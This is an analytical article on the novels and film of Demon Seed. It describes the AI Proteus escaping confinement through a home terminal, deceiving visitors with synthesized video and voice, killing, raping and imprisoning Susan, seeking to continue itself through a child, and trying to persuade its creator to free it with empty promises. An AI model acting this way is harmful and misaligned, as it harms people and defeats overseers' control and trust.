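# Demon Seed and Proteus IV: the novel, the film, the rewrite and their use as a warning about AI

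## The 1973 novel and the ideas needed to read it

*Demon Seed* is a science fiction horror story by the American novelist Dean Koontz about Proteus, an artificial intelligence that gets out of its laboratory and takes control of an automated house. It imprisons Susan, the woman who lives there, and rapes her so that she will bear a child to carry its mind. The versions differ on why Proteus wants the child and how far it gets.

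Demon Seed exists in three versions, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Koontz, Dean R* dates to 1973 (the original novel), 1977 (the film) and 1997 (Koontz's revised novel). Donald Cammell directed the film, which stars Julie Christie and drops most of the sexual obsession that drives the 1973 plot. Koontz rewrote the novel from beginning to end for the 1997 version, so it is closer to a second attempt than a revision. A claim about Proteus may therefore be true of only one version.

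Four terms from writing about AI help with all of them. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Proteus talks like one in a passage from the 1997 novel that a reader quoted on its Goodreads page, where it offers to end famine, war, disease and ageing. The box is the set of limits on what an AI can reach and act on, and Proteus uses the word when it begs its maker to let it out. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as Proteus wants a life in the flesh. An instrumental goal, such as staying switched on, is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Keeping Susan locked in is an instrumental goal for Proteus, because it needs her there until the child is born.

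### From *House of Night* to *Demon Seed*

Koontz wrote the first version in 1972, when he was trying to get out of science fiction. In *DEMON SEED From the Author*, Koontz (2010) recalls that the genre had begun to feel restrictive and that he wanted to write suspense after reading thirty-four John D. MacDonald thrillers in thirty days. He counts *Demon Seed* as one of his last two science fiction novels. According to a note from the time, reprinted on the *Demon Seed* page of the collectors' site Collecting Koontz, he had just finished "another experimental sf novel" and was looking for a market. Times were rough again, but he would not go back to pornography because the market for it was dead and he could no longer stand writing it.

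Koontz called the novel *House of Night*. The publisher at Bantam Books thought this sounded like a gothic romance, and the editor, Alan Ravage, who had come to Bantam from *Playboy*, thought it suggested a novel about a brothel. Koontz writes in the 2010 essay that he no longer remembers where the title *Demon Seed* came from, but in a Facebook post he says the editor recommended it as the less risqué of the two.

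Bantam published the novel in June 1973 as a 182-page paperback priced at 95 cents. The Bedlam Files, a review site, says it was one of six Koontz novels published that year, after ten the year before, and attributes its uneven prose to haste. The novel was no great success until the film came out. Bantam reprinted it in April 1977 with photographs from the film on both covers, and Koontz says it sold nearly two million copies worldwide in a year. The novel was still obscure enough at the time of the film that *Science Fiction Review* mistook it for a novelization and corrected the mistake in its next issue.

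The 1973 text is hard to find, despite having sold so many copies. Koontz later decided that it was more a clever idea than a novel, and the 1997 rewrite has replaced it in the shops. *Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* (2025) relies on the film and the rewrite because its author could not get hold of the older novel. Most of what people know about the 1973 plot therefore comes from a few readers of the old paperback. The fullest account is the review at The Bedlam Files. The scholar Valerie Broege summarised the novel in an essay on technology and sexuality in science fiction, and Collecting Koontz quotes the passage. Contributors to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, list some differences between the versions, and a handful of Goodreads reviewers have read both novels. These readers agree on the outline but disagree about several details and the ending.

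### Susan, the house and Proteus

Koontz set the story in 1995, then more than twenty years away. Susan Abramson, whose surname becomes Harris in the film and the 1997 novel, is a divorced recluse who lives in a mansion she inherited. Her father died when she was a child, and an uncle sexually abused her around that time. The Bedlam Files traces her fear of men and her retreat into the house to those years. TV Tropes describes her as a borderline agoraphobic who rarely goes out.

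A computer runs Susan's house. Broege reports that Koontz describes it as her "father-lover", a machine designed to make her feel secure, happy and reliant on it. This may be the sharpest idea in the novel. Susan cannot trust men, so she has given her safety and a good part of her emotional life to a device designed to earn her trust. Proteus, an experimental computer at a university, then takes over the simpler house computer and presumably inherits her reliance on it.

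The review at The Bedlam Files skips this step and treats Proteus as the house's own computer, which starts to behave erratically as the novel opens. Broege clearly has two machines, and hers is the more specific account. Neither explains how Proteus makes the crossing. (In the film it uses a terminal, a device through which people and a distant computer exchange information.)

Proteus soon tells Susan that it is becoming sentient and intends to use her to start a new race of computerised humans. It seals the doors and windows and subjects her to invasive physical tests. It uses metal tentacles as hands, and they are strong enough to hold or kill a person. It also manipulates her mind through hypnosis and subliminal messages, which are signals too brief or faint for her to notice. The hypnosis makes her captivity worse than confinement alone because it interferes with her judgement, so her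 compliance is poor evidence of what she wants.

According to TV Tropes, an aggressive admirer who has stalked Susan for weeks gets into the house to harass her, and Proteus kills him in front of her. The Bedlam Files adds that the tentacles crush him. He is an odd but rather good choice of victim, because Proteus is holding Susan prisoner when it rids her of a man who would not leave her alone.

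About halfway through the novel, Proteus rapes Susan and she becomes pregnant. The reviewer at The Bedlam Files writes that the act is not entirely unpleasant for either of them, and Broege also mentions a physical response from Susan. But the line the reviewer quotes in support is a boast by Proteus, so the evidence for Susan's pleasure comes from her rapist, which can also hypnotise her.

Proteus then becomes more attached to Susan and uses hypnotic suggestion to make her perform for it sexually every night. After she miscarries, it forces a second pregnancy on her with a new purpose, which is to use the child's body to have sex with her itself.

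The distinction between final and instrumental goals helps explain how Susan's role in the plan changes. At first she is a means, because Proteus needs a woman to bear the child that will begin its new race or, as Broege tells it, a son in whom it can implant its knowledge and personality. After the miscarriage, Proteus wants Susan herself, and the child becomes the means to that end. It may still want the new race as well. Even so, its ambition for a species has shrunk to a fixation on one woman, and it has come to resemble the man it killed.

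Not all readers liked the change. Goodreads reviewer Eloy Cryptkeeper, who quotes the novel in Spanish, thought it began as a promising and original story but abruptly gave way to a self-absorbed machine's fantasies, repeated until they were hard to stomach. His review is on the Goodreads page for *Security*, the German edition. TV Tropes contributors describe a more gradual change, in which Proteus grows more abusive as the novel goes on, while the 1997 Proteus is openly hateful much sooner. But another reader, Louie the Mustache Matos, who first read the novel in high school in the early 1980s, remembers the older Proteus as by far the more aggressive of the two. He was relying on a decades-old memory, so the TV Tropes comparison is probably more reliable, although its contributors do not always distinguish between the versions.

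### Two narrators

The 1973 novel alternates between Susan's side of the story and Proteus's. Proteus occasionally interrupts with observations in the first person. In the 1997 novel, it narrates nearly the whole story.

The Bedlam Files reports that Proteus at one point delivers a scholarly dissertation on why it behaves so unlike a computer. The reviewer finds such interruptions annoying and suspects that Koontz added them to excuse a ridiculous premise. That seems a fair complaint about the craft, but it is hard to see how Koontz could have avoided some explanation. A story in which a computer desires a woman has to account for the desire, since nobody at a university would have built it in on purpose. Proteus tells Susan at the outset that it is becoming sentient, and its desire seems to arise with its sentience. Koontz assumes this link, but a machine could be conscious without caring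 about bodies or sex, and it could pursue a goal ruthlessly without being conscious.

Much of what the reader learns about Proteus's motives comes from Proteus, which has reason to present them favorably. Broege describes it as a computer with a masculine psyche that falls in love with Susan and takes pleasure in looking at her naked. What Proteus sees as love is captivity and rape for Susan, and the double narration presents both perspectives side by side.

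One Goodreads reviewer read both novels in 2022 and preferred the 1973 version, giving it 3.8 stars and the 1997 version 3.3. The reviewer found the 1973 novel claustrophobic throughout, and thought the 1997 novel lost this feeling because Proteus announces its motives from the start and Susan gets much less space. The reviewer also wished Koontz had built the suspense more slowly and done more with Susan's uncertainty about what was real and what was illusion. This does seem like a missed chance, since Susan is under hypnosis and Koontz could have made her half of the story as unreliable as the computer's.

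Opinions also differ on how seriously to take the 1973 Proteus. Koontz, who reread the first version before rewriting it, says flatly that it contained no humour. Another Goodreads reviewer who compared the two novels found a lot of satire in the first, aimed at the way men objectify and abuse women, and thought most readers at the time had missed it. Both can be right, because satire need not be funny. But Koontz does not mention in his essay any intention to satirise male attitudes in 1972, and other readers saw the scenes that would have to be satirical as plain sexual exploitation.

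### The ending and the warning

The accounts differ on how Susan gets free. The Bedlam Files describes a happy ending that feels tacked on, with an altogether implausible last-minute rescue. Broege mentions no rescuer, and in her summary Susan eventually damages Proteus enough to free herself. Matos remembers a physical confrontation between Susan and "the monster", which could mean either the tentacles or the child, but he also remembers Susan as more passive than in the later version.

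One guess that reconciles the accounts is that Susan fights back, damages Proteus and is still in danger when help arrives. Who defeats Proteus affects what kind of story this is. If a rescuer saves her, Proteus loses because somebody happened to turn up. If she disables it on her own, it had a weakness she could find and use from inside the house, despite the locks and the hypnosis. Readers' descriptions of Susan don't settle the question. TV Tropes describes her as growing stronger-willed and openly defiant during her captivity, while the reviewer at The Bedlam Files thinks she is assertive or submissive depending on what the plot needs next.

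Critics have not always treated the novel as a story about computers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups it with Koontz's *Beastchild* (1970) as a tale of a monstrous child, where the horror is what might be hiding beneath human skin. Robotics Through Science Fiction, in *Demon Seed* (2018), credits the novel with starting the line of horror stories about people trapped by their smart houses.

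Koontz himself identified the machine as the larger threat. In a closing passage that The Bedlam Files quotes, people were so busy with their petty differences of race and philosophy that "men had ignored the much larger threat which had grown behind them". Eloy Cryptkeeper quotes the same sentence from the Spanish translation, where the threat takes shape on the horizon. The English is better, because people could see a threat on the horizon if they looked up, and Koontz's point is that they were facing the wrong way.

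The reviewer finds this preachy, like Koontz's later novels, and it is certainly a large moral to draw from one woman's ordeal in one house. Proteus's first plan, to create a new race, partly justifies the scale. But by the end Proteus is mostly focused on Susan, and a fixation on one captive is a strange example of a danger to all humanity. The sentence also blames inattention without explaining what anyone should have been watching. The plot is more specific about what went wrong. Proteus was able to take over the single computer that controlled every door in the house, and Susan had learned to rely on that computer.

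## The 1977 film: how Proteus IV gets out and what it does

In the film, Proteus gets into Susan's house through a terminal in her husband's basement laboratory. Her husband, Alex Harris, built Proteus and leads the project. He has automated the house, and a computer called Alfred controls its doors, cameras, kitchen and heavy steel shutters. The laboratory also contains Joshua, a robot that is little more than a mechanical arm on a motorised wheelchair.

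The couple are separating after their young daughter's death from leukemia. The review site Frame Rated traces the rift to how they each grieve: Susan wants her husband to break down and throw things, while he buries himself in work. He moves out and leaves her the house. Susan is a child psychologist who sees patients and expects to come and go as she likes, whereas in the 1973 novel she is a recluse.

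### The box and the terminal

In the film, the computer is called Proteus IV and belongs to a company called ICON. According to Frame Rated, mining companies, financial corporations and the military paid for it, and they have promised Harris 20% of the computer's time for pure research. Proteus IV has a partly organic processor, and the staff are feeding it all of human knowledge.

In under four days Proteus works out a treatment for leukemia, the disease that killed Harris's daughter. The AI researcher David Pynadath quotes the film's figure of "91 hours of pure theory" in a mock advice column for evil computers (Pynadath (2008), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*). At a demonstration, one of the managers immediately asks whether anyone is patenting the treatment. A linguist, Soong Yen, is there reading Chinese history to Proteus, and Harris asks Proteus what it thinks of the passage. It answers,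 then begins to theorise on its own, and Soong Yen becomes agitated and shuts the system down.

The next day Proteus asks to speak to Harris. It has received a request for a program to mine the ocean floor and wants to know why. Harris tells it its job is to answer questions, not ask them. Proteus then asks for a terminal to study man, "his isometric body and his glass-jaw mind", and Harris says none are free. When it asks when he will let it "out of this box", he laughs at it for some time. Proteus plays the laugh back to him on a video screen, which *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* interprets as a son mocking his father.

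Harris switches the system off and leaves, and Proteus switches itself back on. Harris doesn't seem to know it can do this. He does know that Proteus asks questions nobody gave it, wants to study people and wants to get out. He finds this funny, presumably because he thinks it can't act on any of it.

Accounts of the film differ on how Proteus got access to the home terminal. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the terminal the "inadvertent exception" in a shutdown of all the terminals. Paul Sherman, in *Demon Seed on DVD*, a review for Turner Classic Movies, writes that it was already shut down and that Proteus enabled it. A plot summary in a 2008 copy of Wikipedia, a weak but detailed source, may explain both versions. Before moving out, Harris phones his colleague Walter Gabler and asks him to shut the terminal down, and on the night of the takeover it starts up. Either Gabler never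 shut it down or he did so in a way that Proteus could reverse remotely. The second seems a little more likely, since a terminal has to be off before it can start up. It is also more worrying, because the precaution would have failed even if everyone had done their job.

Proteus eventually refuses to do the mining work. It calls "the destruction of thousands of millions of sea creatures" for metal insane, and tells its owners, "I refuse to assist you in your rape of the Earth". Frame Rated places this refusal before the escape and treats it as the cause, saying that Proteus realises its owners will not tolerate a refusal and looks for a way to survive. But Triskaidekafiles' *Demon Seed (1977)*, a scene-by-scene recap on a horror fan site, has Harris learn of the refusal when Proteus is already holding Susan prisoner. The order of the music on the soundtrack album fits the recap. If the recap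 is right, Proteus broke out because it wanted a terminal and Harris had refused to give it one, not because its principles had put it in danger.

### The takeover of the house

Proteus briefly sets off the alarm on its way in. Susan wakes, Alfred's voice assures her that all is well, and she goes back to bed. In the morning Proteus watches her in the shower through a camera and adds cream, which she doesn't take, to her coffee. She assumes the house computer has a fault and phones Gabler to ask him to look at it.

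Then she tries to go out, but the front door does not respond. Proteus closes the shutters, blocks her phone calls and tells her who it is. She tries to cut the power, but an electric shock knocks her unconscious. Joshua carries her to the basement, where Proteus ties her down, cuts off her clothes and examines her by force, without yet telling her what the tests are for.

Gabler arrives while Susan is still tied up. Proteus shows him a synthesised image of her on a screen at the front door and uses a synthesised version of her voice to tell him that everything is fine. Gabler thinks she seems oddly flat, but he can hardly dispute her word that she is all right, so he leaves.

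The next day Susan refuses the breakfast Proteus has prepared, smears scrambled egg over a camera and shuts Joshua out of the kitchen. Proteus locks her in and turns up the heat until the floor burns her and she collapses. Meanwhile, it has been building itself a better body in the basement, a large polyhedron of metal triangles that unfolds like a toy snake and can do heavy lifting and delicate laboratory work.

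Gabler is suspicious and comes back. This time Proteus lets him in and orders Susan to reassure him, but she cannot convince him. When he says he will fetch Harris, Proteus immediately sends in Joshua, now armed with a laser. Gabler fends it off and goes down to the basement, where the polyhedron closes around him and beheads him. He is the only person Proteus kills in the film. On both visits Proteus had been willing to let him leave as long as he believed nothing was wrong, so it seems to kill him only to stop him from alerting Harris. Nobody from the institute seems to come looking for him, although Susan's pregnancy alone lasts another four weeks.

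### "The mathematics of necessity"

Proteus tells Susan that it wants a child and that she will bear it. It wants the child partly because a body appeals to it. Reverse Shot's *Enter the Blue Void* describes the child as one who can touch and feel the physical world as Proteus cannot, and Proteus itself talks of feeling the sun on its face. Proteus seems to want this physical experience as a final goal.

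Proteus also has a use for the child. "I am a machine that offers man the triumph of reason", it complains, and people rejected the offer. "My child will not be so easily ignored." Sherman thinks this is about the environment, and that Proteus wants its opposition to projects like the mining to outlive it. Frame Rated emphasises survival, since people who would switch off a machine without much thought might hesitate to kill a child. These explanations are compatible. A robot with Proteus's mind could walk around in the sun, but its owners could dismantle it, so both explanations require a child that people will accept.

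This is also why Proteus tries so hard to win Susan over. It could impregnate her without her cooperation, but it needs her to love the child afterwards. It tries hypnosis, and threatens to work directly on her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, if she keeps resisting. It says it would rather not break her mind, and seems to regard this as a concession.

Susan picks up a blowtorch that Gabler had dropped, destroys some of the kitchen cameras and threatens to kill herself. Proteus has already lured Amy, a girl Susan treats, to the house, and it shows Susan what looks like Amy's electrocution at the front door. Susan falters long enough for Proteus to disarm her. Proteus then reveals that the death was a simulation and warns her that the next one could be real. Pynadath, who reads their struggle as a problem in game theory, thinks that Proteus recognises Susan's threat as empty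 and ignores it, but Proteus would probably not have needed Amy if it had thought Susan was bluffing.

Proteus IV defends all this with arithmetic. It tells Susan that if "the deaths of 10,000 children were necessary" for the birth of its own child, it "would destroy them". When she is horrified, it says she does not understand "the mathematics of necessity".

The sum is hard to reconcile with Proteus's other views. Triskaidekafiles points out that Proteus will not kill sea creatures or "rape" the planet for its owners but is willing to kill people and rape a woman for itself. It takes over a communications satellite to appear on television, where it contrasts its owners' interest in the cobalt market with its own concern for "the future of your children".

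The position can be made consistent if only the number of lives matters. Pynadath notes that Proteus sees the child as someone who will save the world. Saving the world might then justify 10,000 deaths. But only Proteus has predicted that the child will do this, and nobody else can check the prediction. The argument also requires the child to be necessary, and Proteus's own record is evidence against that. It found a treatment for leukemia in four days as a machine in a laboratory, with no body and no heir. The reasoning assumes that Proteus must have what it wants, and leaves open only how many deaths this would justify.

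Susan eventually gives in. Frame Rated says that she consents "under prolonged duress" after Proteus promises to give the child the likeness of her dead daughter, although other plot summaries reveal the likeness only in the final scene. Proteus has already imprisoned her, killed her visitor and threatened both her brain and a child in her care, so what follows is rape, whatever she says beforehand. Sherman's remark that the film contains "no literal rape" is wrong in any ordinary sense of the word.

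Proteus rewrites the genetic code of one of Susan's own cells to make a substitute for sperm. During the impregnation it shows her "things that I alone have seen", a long abstract sequence of lights and galaxies that most reviewers compare to the end of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film scholar Christine Cornea, in a book excerpted on the *Demon Seed (Film)* page of the Collecting Koontz site, points out that here, unlike in *2001*, a computer produces the images, and does so to seduce and pacify an unwilling victim. The Dissolve's *Part Eight*, an essay on science fiction films, calls the light show a gift for submitting. Cornea's description is better, because the show is another way for Proteus to control Susan.

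### The late shutdown and the child

The pregnancy lasts 28 days. Proteus makes Susan eat for the child's sake, delivers it and puts it into an incubator before she can see it.

Proteus's makers have been slow to react. They knew it had refused to work on the mine, but according to the Triskaidekafiles recap they are more alarmed that it has pointed a telescope array towards Orion to get pictures for Susan. They reason that if it can do that, it might take over a satellite or a nuclear weapon. The recap considers this a silly place to draw the line, but it is a little more reasonable than that, because moving the telescope shows that Proteus can act on equipment outside the laboratory. By then, though, it has already been controlling equipment in Harris's house for weeks.

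Harris cannot see how Proteus is managing this without a terminal. Then his boss mentions that people at the institute had already worried about the security of the one in Harris's home, and Harris rushes back there. He needed this reminder even though, if the 2008 summary is right, he had asked Gabler to close the terminal.

Proteus lets him in. It tells the couple to leave the child in the incubator for another five days, and then it stops working. Viewers disagree about who is responsible. Triskaidekafiles, Pynadath and *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* all say that the institute shuts it down. On the film podcast The Next Reel, Pete Wright argues that Proteus knows this is coming and destroys itself first. He reasons that nothing the staff could do at their end would make it explode. His co-host, Andy Nelson, thought the staff were turning it off. Proteus's line "The men who own me are at last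 admitting their fear of me" fits either version. Wright's version better explains the explosion, and the two differ little if the staff have already begun the shutdown.

Proteus has imprisoned, raped and killed to reach this point, yet it calmly accepts the end of the machine once the child is alive. Staying switched on was apparently an instrumental goal, which the child has made unnecessary.

Susan wants to destroy the child and Harris wants to save it. She pulls out a tube or cable, the incubator opens, and a figure in metal armour gets up and falls over. Harris peels away the shell and finds a girl of about five who looks exactly like their daughter. She says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice.

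Wright sees the likeness as Proteus's last and best manipulation, because Proteus knows these two people well enough to make something they cannot bring themselves to kill. The film ends before showing whether he is right about them, but it does put Proteus's mind, or at least its voice, in a human body. The 1997 Proteus fails at this last step. In the film, Proteus had told Susan that the child was human and would "supersede computers", which could be a reassurance or a threat, depending on what the girl does next.

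### Production and reception

Producer Herb Jaffe bought the rights soon after the novel came out, and his son Robert, who shares the writing credit with Roger O. Hirson, finished a script in 1975. Brian De Palma reportedly turned the film down before MGM offered it to Donald Cammell, who had co-directed *Performance* (1970) and needed the money. Kimberly Lindbergs, in Turner Classic Movies' *Demon Seed*, writes that Cammell would direct only if Julie Christie starred. He also had Marlon Brando in mind for Harris, but the studio did not want two difficult men on one production, and the part went to Fritz Weaver. Cammell shot the film between June and August 1976. Robert Vaughn, who voiced Proteus without a credit, never met Christie during production.

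Sources give the release date as either April 1 or April 8, 1977. Both may be right, since reviews appeared in Los Angeles and Philadelphia in the first two days of April and in New York a week later.

Many of those reviews were scathing. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* called the film "gadget-happy American moviemaking at its most ponderously silly". Rex Reed called it "pure trash" in the *New York Daily News*, and Gene Siskel of the *Chicago Tribune* thought Christie should not have been in it. In *Time*, Richard Schickel complained that the holes in the plot were big enough "to drive 12 Proteuses through". The plot does have holes; for example, Proteus needs Susan because it cannot build a womb, but it can build an incubator that turns a newborn into a five-year-old within days.

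Gary Arnold made a more interesting objection in *The Washington Post*, that Cammell had a satire about the battle of the sexes "staring him in the face" and played it dumb. In Britain, John Pym complained in *The Monthly Film Bulletin* that the film did too little with the relationship between Susan and Proteus, and he wanted a more sympathetic computer to contrast with its creators. The film does start out that way, with a machine that cures a disease while its owners think about patents. But it would have been difficult to keep Proteus sympathetic after the kidnapping without seeming to excuse it, and in *Frame Rated*'s view, Cammell already makes the audience care about Proteus.

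*Variety* reviewed the film favourably and praised the cast and crew for handling a story "fraught with potential misstep". Kevin Thomas of the *Los Angeles Times* found it fairly scary and admired its style and intelligence, but wished it had some wit to relieve the earnestness. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called it extraordinary and complained that the studio was "foolishly" selling it as horror.

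Koontz, who considers the film good and solid, makes the same complaint at greater length. He says the studio decided late on that science fiction never made money, cut the advertising budget and replaced a classy poster with a sleazy campaign that more or less promised that Christie would appear naked. One tagline began "Never was a woman violated as profanely". He thinks the campaign put off anyone who might have liked the film, which did mediocre business. *Star Wars* opened within two months and proved the studio wrong about science fiction.

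Koontz also remembers critics who thought the story ridiculous because Harris has a computer at home. They said everyone knew that computers were enormous and expensive and always would be. Koontz names none of these critics and clearly enjoys the anecdote, so he may have exaggerated how common the objection was. Canby, Schickel and the others disliked the film for other reasons. The objection would be odd in any case, since Harris runs a vast computing project and is one of the few people in 1977 who might plausibly have taken a terminal home.

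## The 1997 rewrite: Proteus argues for its own release

In the 1997 novel, Proteus tells the story after it has lost. It is confined to its laboratory, without access to its cameras, Susan's house or outside data, and pleads with Alex Harris, its creator and Susan's ex-husband, to let it out. Connected Events Matter's *Demon Seed by Dean Koontz* quotes the opening lines, "This darkness troubles me. I yearn for the light", and Proteus soon begs to see, hear and live. It recounts Susan's captivity and its own crimes as part of this plea.

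### Why Koontz started again

In 1997, as Berkley Books prepared to reissue *Demon Seed*, Koontz reread the novel a quarter of a century after writing it. He decided that it was "more a clever idea than it was a novel" and that its once cutting-edge technology was now antique, so he rewrote it, which he says he enjoyed. The Bedlam Files argues that his phrase applies to the rewrite, which has an even simpler plot. Scott Rhee, a Goodreads reviewer who had read the older version at school, thought the new one was probably better but "not the same novel".

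Koontz also made it a comedy. He describes the humour as dry and says Proteus is unaware of it, because Proteus has vast ivory-tower intelligence but no common sense. Readers on Goodreads give examples. Proteus takes the theories of a psychiatrist played by Barbra Streisand as seriously as those of Freud and Jung, and it consults the Marquis de Sade as an expert on relationships. When Susan faints in horror at its plans, it tries to charm her with a series of voices, including those of Tom Hanks and Fozzie Bear.

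Another Goodreads reviewer, Ethan, could not believe that anything so stupid was the smartest entity on the planet. Koontz would presumably answer that Proteus's stupidity is the joke. Still, its inability to predict how a kidnapped woman will react to a Muppet raises a doubt about whether it is a superintelligence, even though it can redesign a human embryo.

Koontz also writes more seriously about Proteus in the 2010 essay, calling it "the ultimate intellectual", obsessed with one big idea and willing to reach utopia at any cost. He compares it to Marx, Freud, Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but adds that it could not kill even a tiny fraction as many people as a human being with a utopian movement could. This nearly reverses the moral of the 1973 novel, which treated the machine as the larger threat.

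### Susan, Shenk and Arling

In the 1997 version, Susan is a computer expert who designs virtual-reality games. She still lives in seclusion, but TV Tropes describes her as a successful businesswoman who fights Proteus from the start. Her abuser is now her father, Alfred, who molested her between the ages of five and seventeen. She has named the house computer after him, and *Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* suggests that she enjoys giving orders to an Alfred who has to obey.

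She has also written a virtual reality therapy program for herself. In it she becomes a child again and relives scenes with her father, scripted so that she can defend herself as she could not at the time. There is one scenario she has never run, based on his threats to kill her if she resisted. According to TV Tropes, finally running it gives her the courage to attack Proteus. Proteus watches at least one of her sessions, so it has seen her practise standing up to a man who had complete power over her, but it still doesn't expect her to do the same to it in the basement.

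Proteus again gets in through a terminal in the basement. It speculates that Harris left the terminal there so that Susan could contact him once she regretted the divorce. No other remote terminal was connected to an automated house, and Proteus admits that it was very lucky to find one in the home of a woman who could bear a child.

Shenk, a violent convict, replaces the tentacles of the 1973 novel and the film's robots. The Bedlam Files calls him a reanimated corpse, while TV Tropes says he is an escaped criminal whom Proteus controls through experimental brain implants meant to modify his behaviour. The plot shows that he is alive. Proteus breaks him out of prison and then rarely lets him eat, sleep or wash, which leaves him famished and exhausted. He groans and thrashes against his restraints when Proteus relaxes its control, and Susan eventually kills him by cutting his throat. A Goodreads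 reviewer also quotes a line from the novel about his past: "He'd had a lot of fun with knives over the years." His smell and appearance may have misled the reviewer at The Bedlam Files.

The same reviewer is also wrong to write that Susan gets through the 1997 novel "unmolested". The rewrite drops the 1973 scenes of hypnosis and sexual performance, but Proteus still rapes her. It has Shenk beat her unconscious and tie her to a bed, and it impregnates her by force with medical instruments.

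The rewrite also changes the man who dies in the house. In the 1973 version he is a stalker, and his death is the one killing that a reader might have counted in Proteus's favor. In the 1997 version he is Fritz Arling, a loyal employee who runs Susan's household and comes back at the wrong moment. Shenk kills him with a meat cleaver, and Proteus makes Susan watch and then listen, which it regards as discipline.

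### A prisoner's testimony

Proteus constantly assures Harris that it is truthful, modest and opposed to violence. It says of the truth, "I can be a bore about the subject". It also says it is "not bragging" about its intellect, because it has no inflated ego and is "a well-balanced entity". Its own account of what it did makes these assurances harder to believe.

Proteus says that it loves Susan and never meant to harm her. It also admits to reading her diary, which it calls an indiscretion, and to hating her because she can taste her food. It was tempted to kill her, and it seems to think it deserves credit for not doing so. It has already locked her in when it calls her its own, then corrects itself and says that nobody can own her and that she is merely in its care.

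When Susan fights back, Proteus admits that it "used Shenk to strike her" but insists that she drove it to this. It then appeals to Harris as a man who has been married to her, telling him "you know how she is". In this confession, Proteus is the one who strikes and Shenk is its instrument. But a moment later, when Shenk's hands are on her face, Proteus calls them his "clumsy, filthy hands" and describes itself as restraining him.

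Arling's murder is the hardest to explain away. Proteus frees Shenk to carry it out, then treats the killing as Shenk's work. TV Tropes partly excuses Proteus on the grounds that it struggles to control Shenk and has to allow him a murder to keep him obedient. But Proteus had promised Susan that it controlled Shenk completely and would never let him hurt her. Either it chose to have Arling killed, or it lied to her about a killer it had brought into her home. It used the murder to punish her, which suggests that it chose the killing.

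Proteus also blames its makers. The publisher's description at Bookends quotes its complaint that they expected it to become conscious but gave "surprisingly little consideration" to whether it would then develop needs and emotions, a development it calls inevitable. It also argues that it is male because 96% of the scientists and mathematicians on the project were men and built a male bias into its logic circuits. Rhee reads its misogyny similarly, as something it learned from studying the world of men. Both complaints may have some merit, but they are also convenient for Proteus's defense because they explain why it wanted a woman and a body without addressing why it was entitled to take them.

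Susan narrated half of the 1973 novel, but in the rewrite even her words come to us through Proteus. It calls its audience "a hostile court", and readers have no other witness. One way to judge its account is to separate the statements that help Proteus from those that hurt it. It has every reason to exaggerate its love for Susan and its hopes for mankind, so its word on these is worth little. Its accounts of the beating, the diary and the cleaver are more believable because it has no obvious reason to invent them.

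This method leaves some claims unsettled, such as Proteus's claim that Harris abused Susan during their marriage, which it says it learned from her diary. Most readers accept this. *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* suggests that Proteus may have made it up out of jealousy, or to make its own abuse look less bad. I would lean towards believing Proteus if Harris were the only listener, since he would recognise a lie and Proteus wants his mercy. But Proteus also mentions "transcripts of these proceedings", so other people will presumably read what it says, and it could gain by discrediting the man who keeps it locked up.

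The method also works only because Proteus argues its case so badly. A better liar would have left out the diary and described the beating in a less damaging way. Harris is in the position of the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person pretends to be a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out.

Readers disagree about whether the narration succeeds as fiction. *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* (2026), a review of the film and the 1997 novel, calls the voice pitch-perfect, "dry and funny and seemingly sympathetic yet quite obviously a monster", even though the reviewer normally hates stories told by the villain. Tim, on Goodreads, found the endless repetition maddening and complained that Koontz had reduced Susan, the only person with a reason to be afraid, to a minor character. Tim's second point is stronger, because Koontz gave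 Susan a career, a history and a better fight but let her captor do nearly all the talking.

### The offer

Proteus also promises that if Harris releases it and restores its access to "all the databanks", it will abolish poverty, famine, war and disease. Within three years, it says, it will discover the cause of ageing and how to prevent it, and then make the old young again. It promises to show people how to travel faster than light. It also promises to cure baldness, bad breath and constipation, and says it "can quickly eliminate the embarrassment of dandruff".

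The dandruff cure is a funny detail that also exposes a weakness in the offer. Proteus can already talk to Harris, so if it had a quick cure for dandruff, it could describe the cure and let him test it without releasing Proteus. The film's Proteus earned some trust in this way by working out a treatment for leukemia in the laboratory. In the long passage that a Goodreads reviewer quotes, the 1997 Proteus gives no such sample. It asks for its freedom first and promises to deliver later, when nobody could make it keep its word. It might reply that it needs the databanks to do the research, which is plausible for ageing, but access to them would also make it hard to confine again.

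Soon after promising everyone joy, Proteus loses its temper. It tells humanity "I hate you", says it would like everyone dead, and demands in capital letters to be let out. It then says, "Please disregard my output immediately preceding these words", and explains that many of the statements were errors and should be removed from the transcript. It blames an evil twin, says this is a joke, and finally claims that the outburst was a prank.

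These excuses contradict each other, because an error is unintended and a prank is deliberate. Harris cannot know which mood would govern Proteus after its release, and by then he could not ask it to disregard its output.

Proteus intended to move its mind into Susan's child, grow up to become her lover, and father a second child that would be an exact copy of the first and also contain its mind. Every later child would be Proteus too. "I would be many and immortal", it says. This fits poorly with its claim to serve mankind, since the new race would consist of Proteus. Even as it pleads with Harris for release, it considers which film stars and models might replace Susan, including Winona Ryder and Halle Berry, and so more or less tells him that it would do the same thing again.

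*Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* questions whether even Proteus's misery in the opening is real or only a means of getting another terminal. It could be both. Proteus may well suffer in the dark, which would be a reason to treat it less cruelly but would not make its promises any more reliable.

### The plugs and the unfinished ending

Susan wins by lying better than Proteus does. After four weeks of pregnancy, which Proteus has accelerated, the child is moved to an incubator in the basement to finish growing. When Proteus is ready to move its mind into the child's body, Susan comes down and pretends to accept her place as its companion. Proteus believes her, apparently because this is what it has wanted to hear all along. She has been studying the room and has found the power source, and she pulls all the plugs out of the wall before Proteus can send Shenk to stop her.

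The lights go out with everything else. Proteus still controls Shenk through his implants, but Shenk cannot see. Susan has memorised where the surgical instruments are, so she finds one by touch and cuts his throat. He knocks over the incubator as he falls, and the child tumbles out without Proteus's mind in it. In the film, the child gets up and speaks in Proteus's voice.

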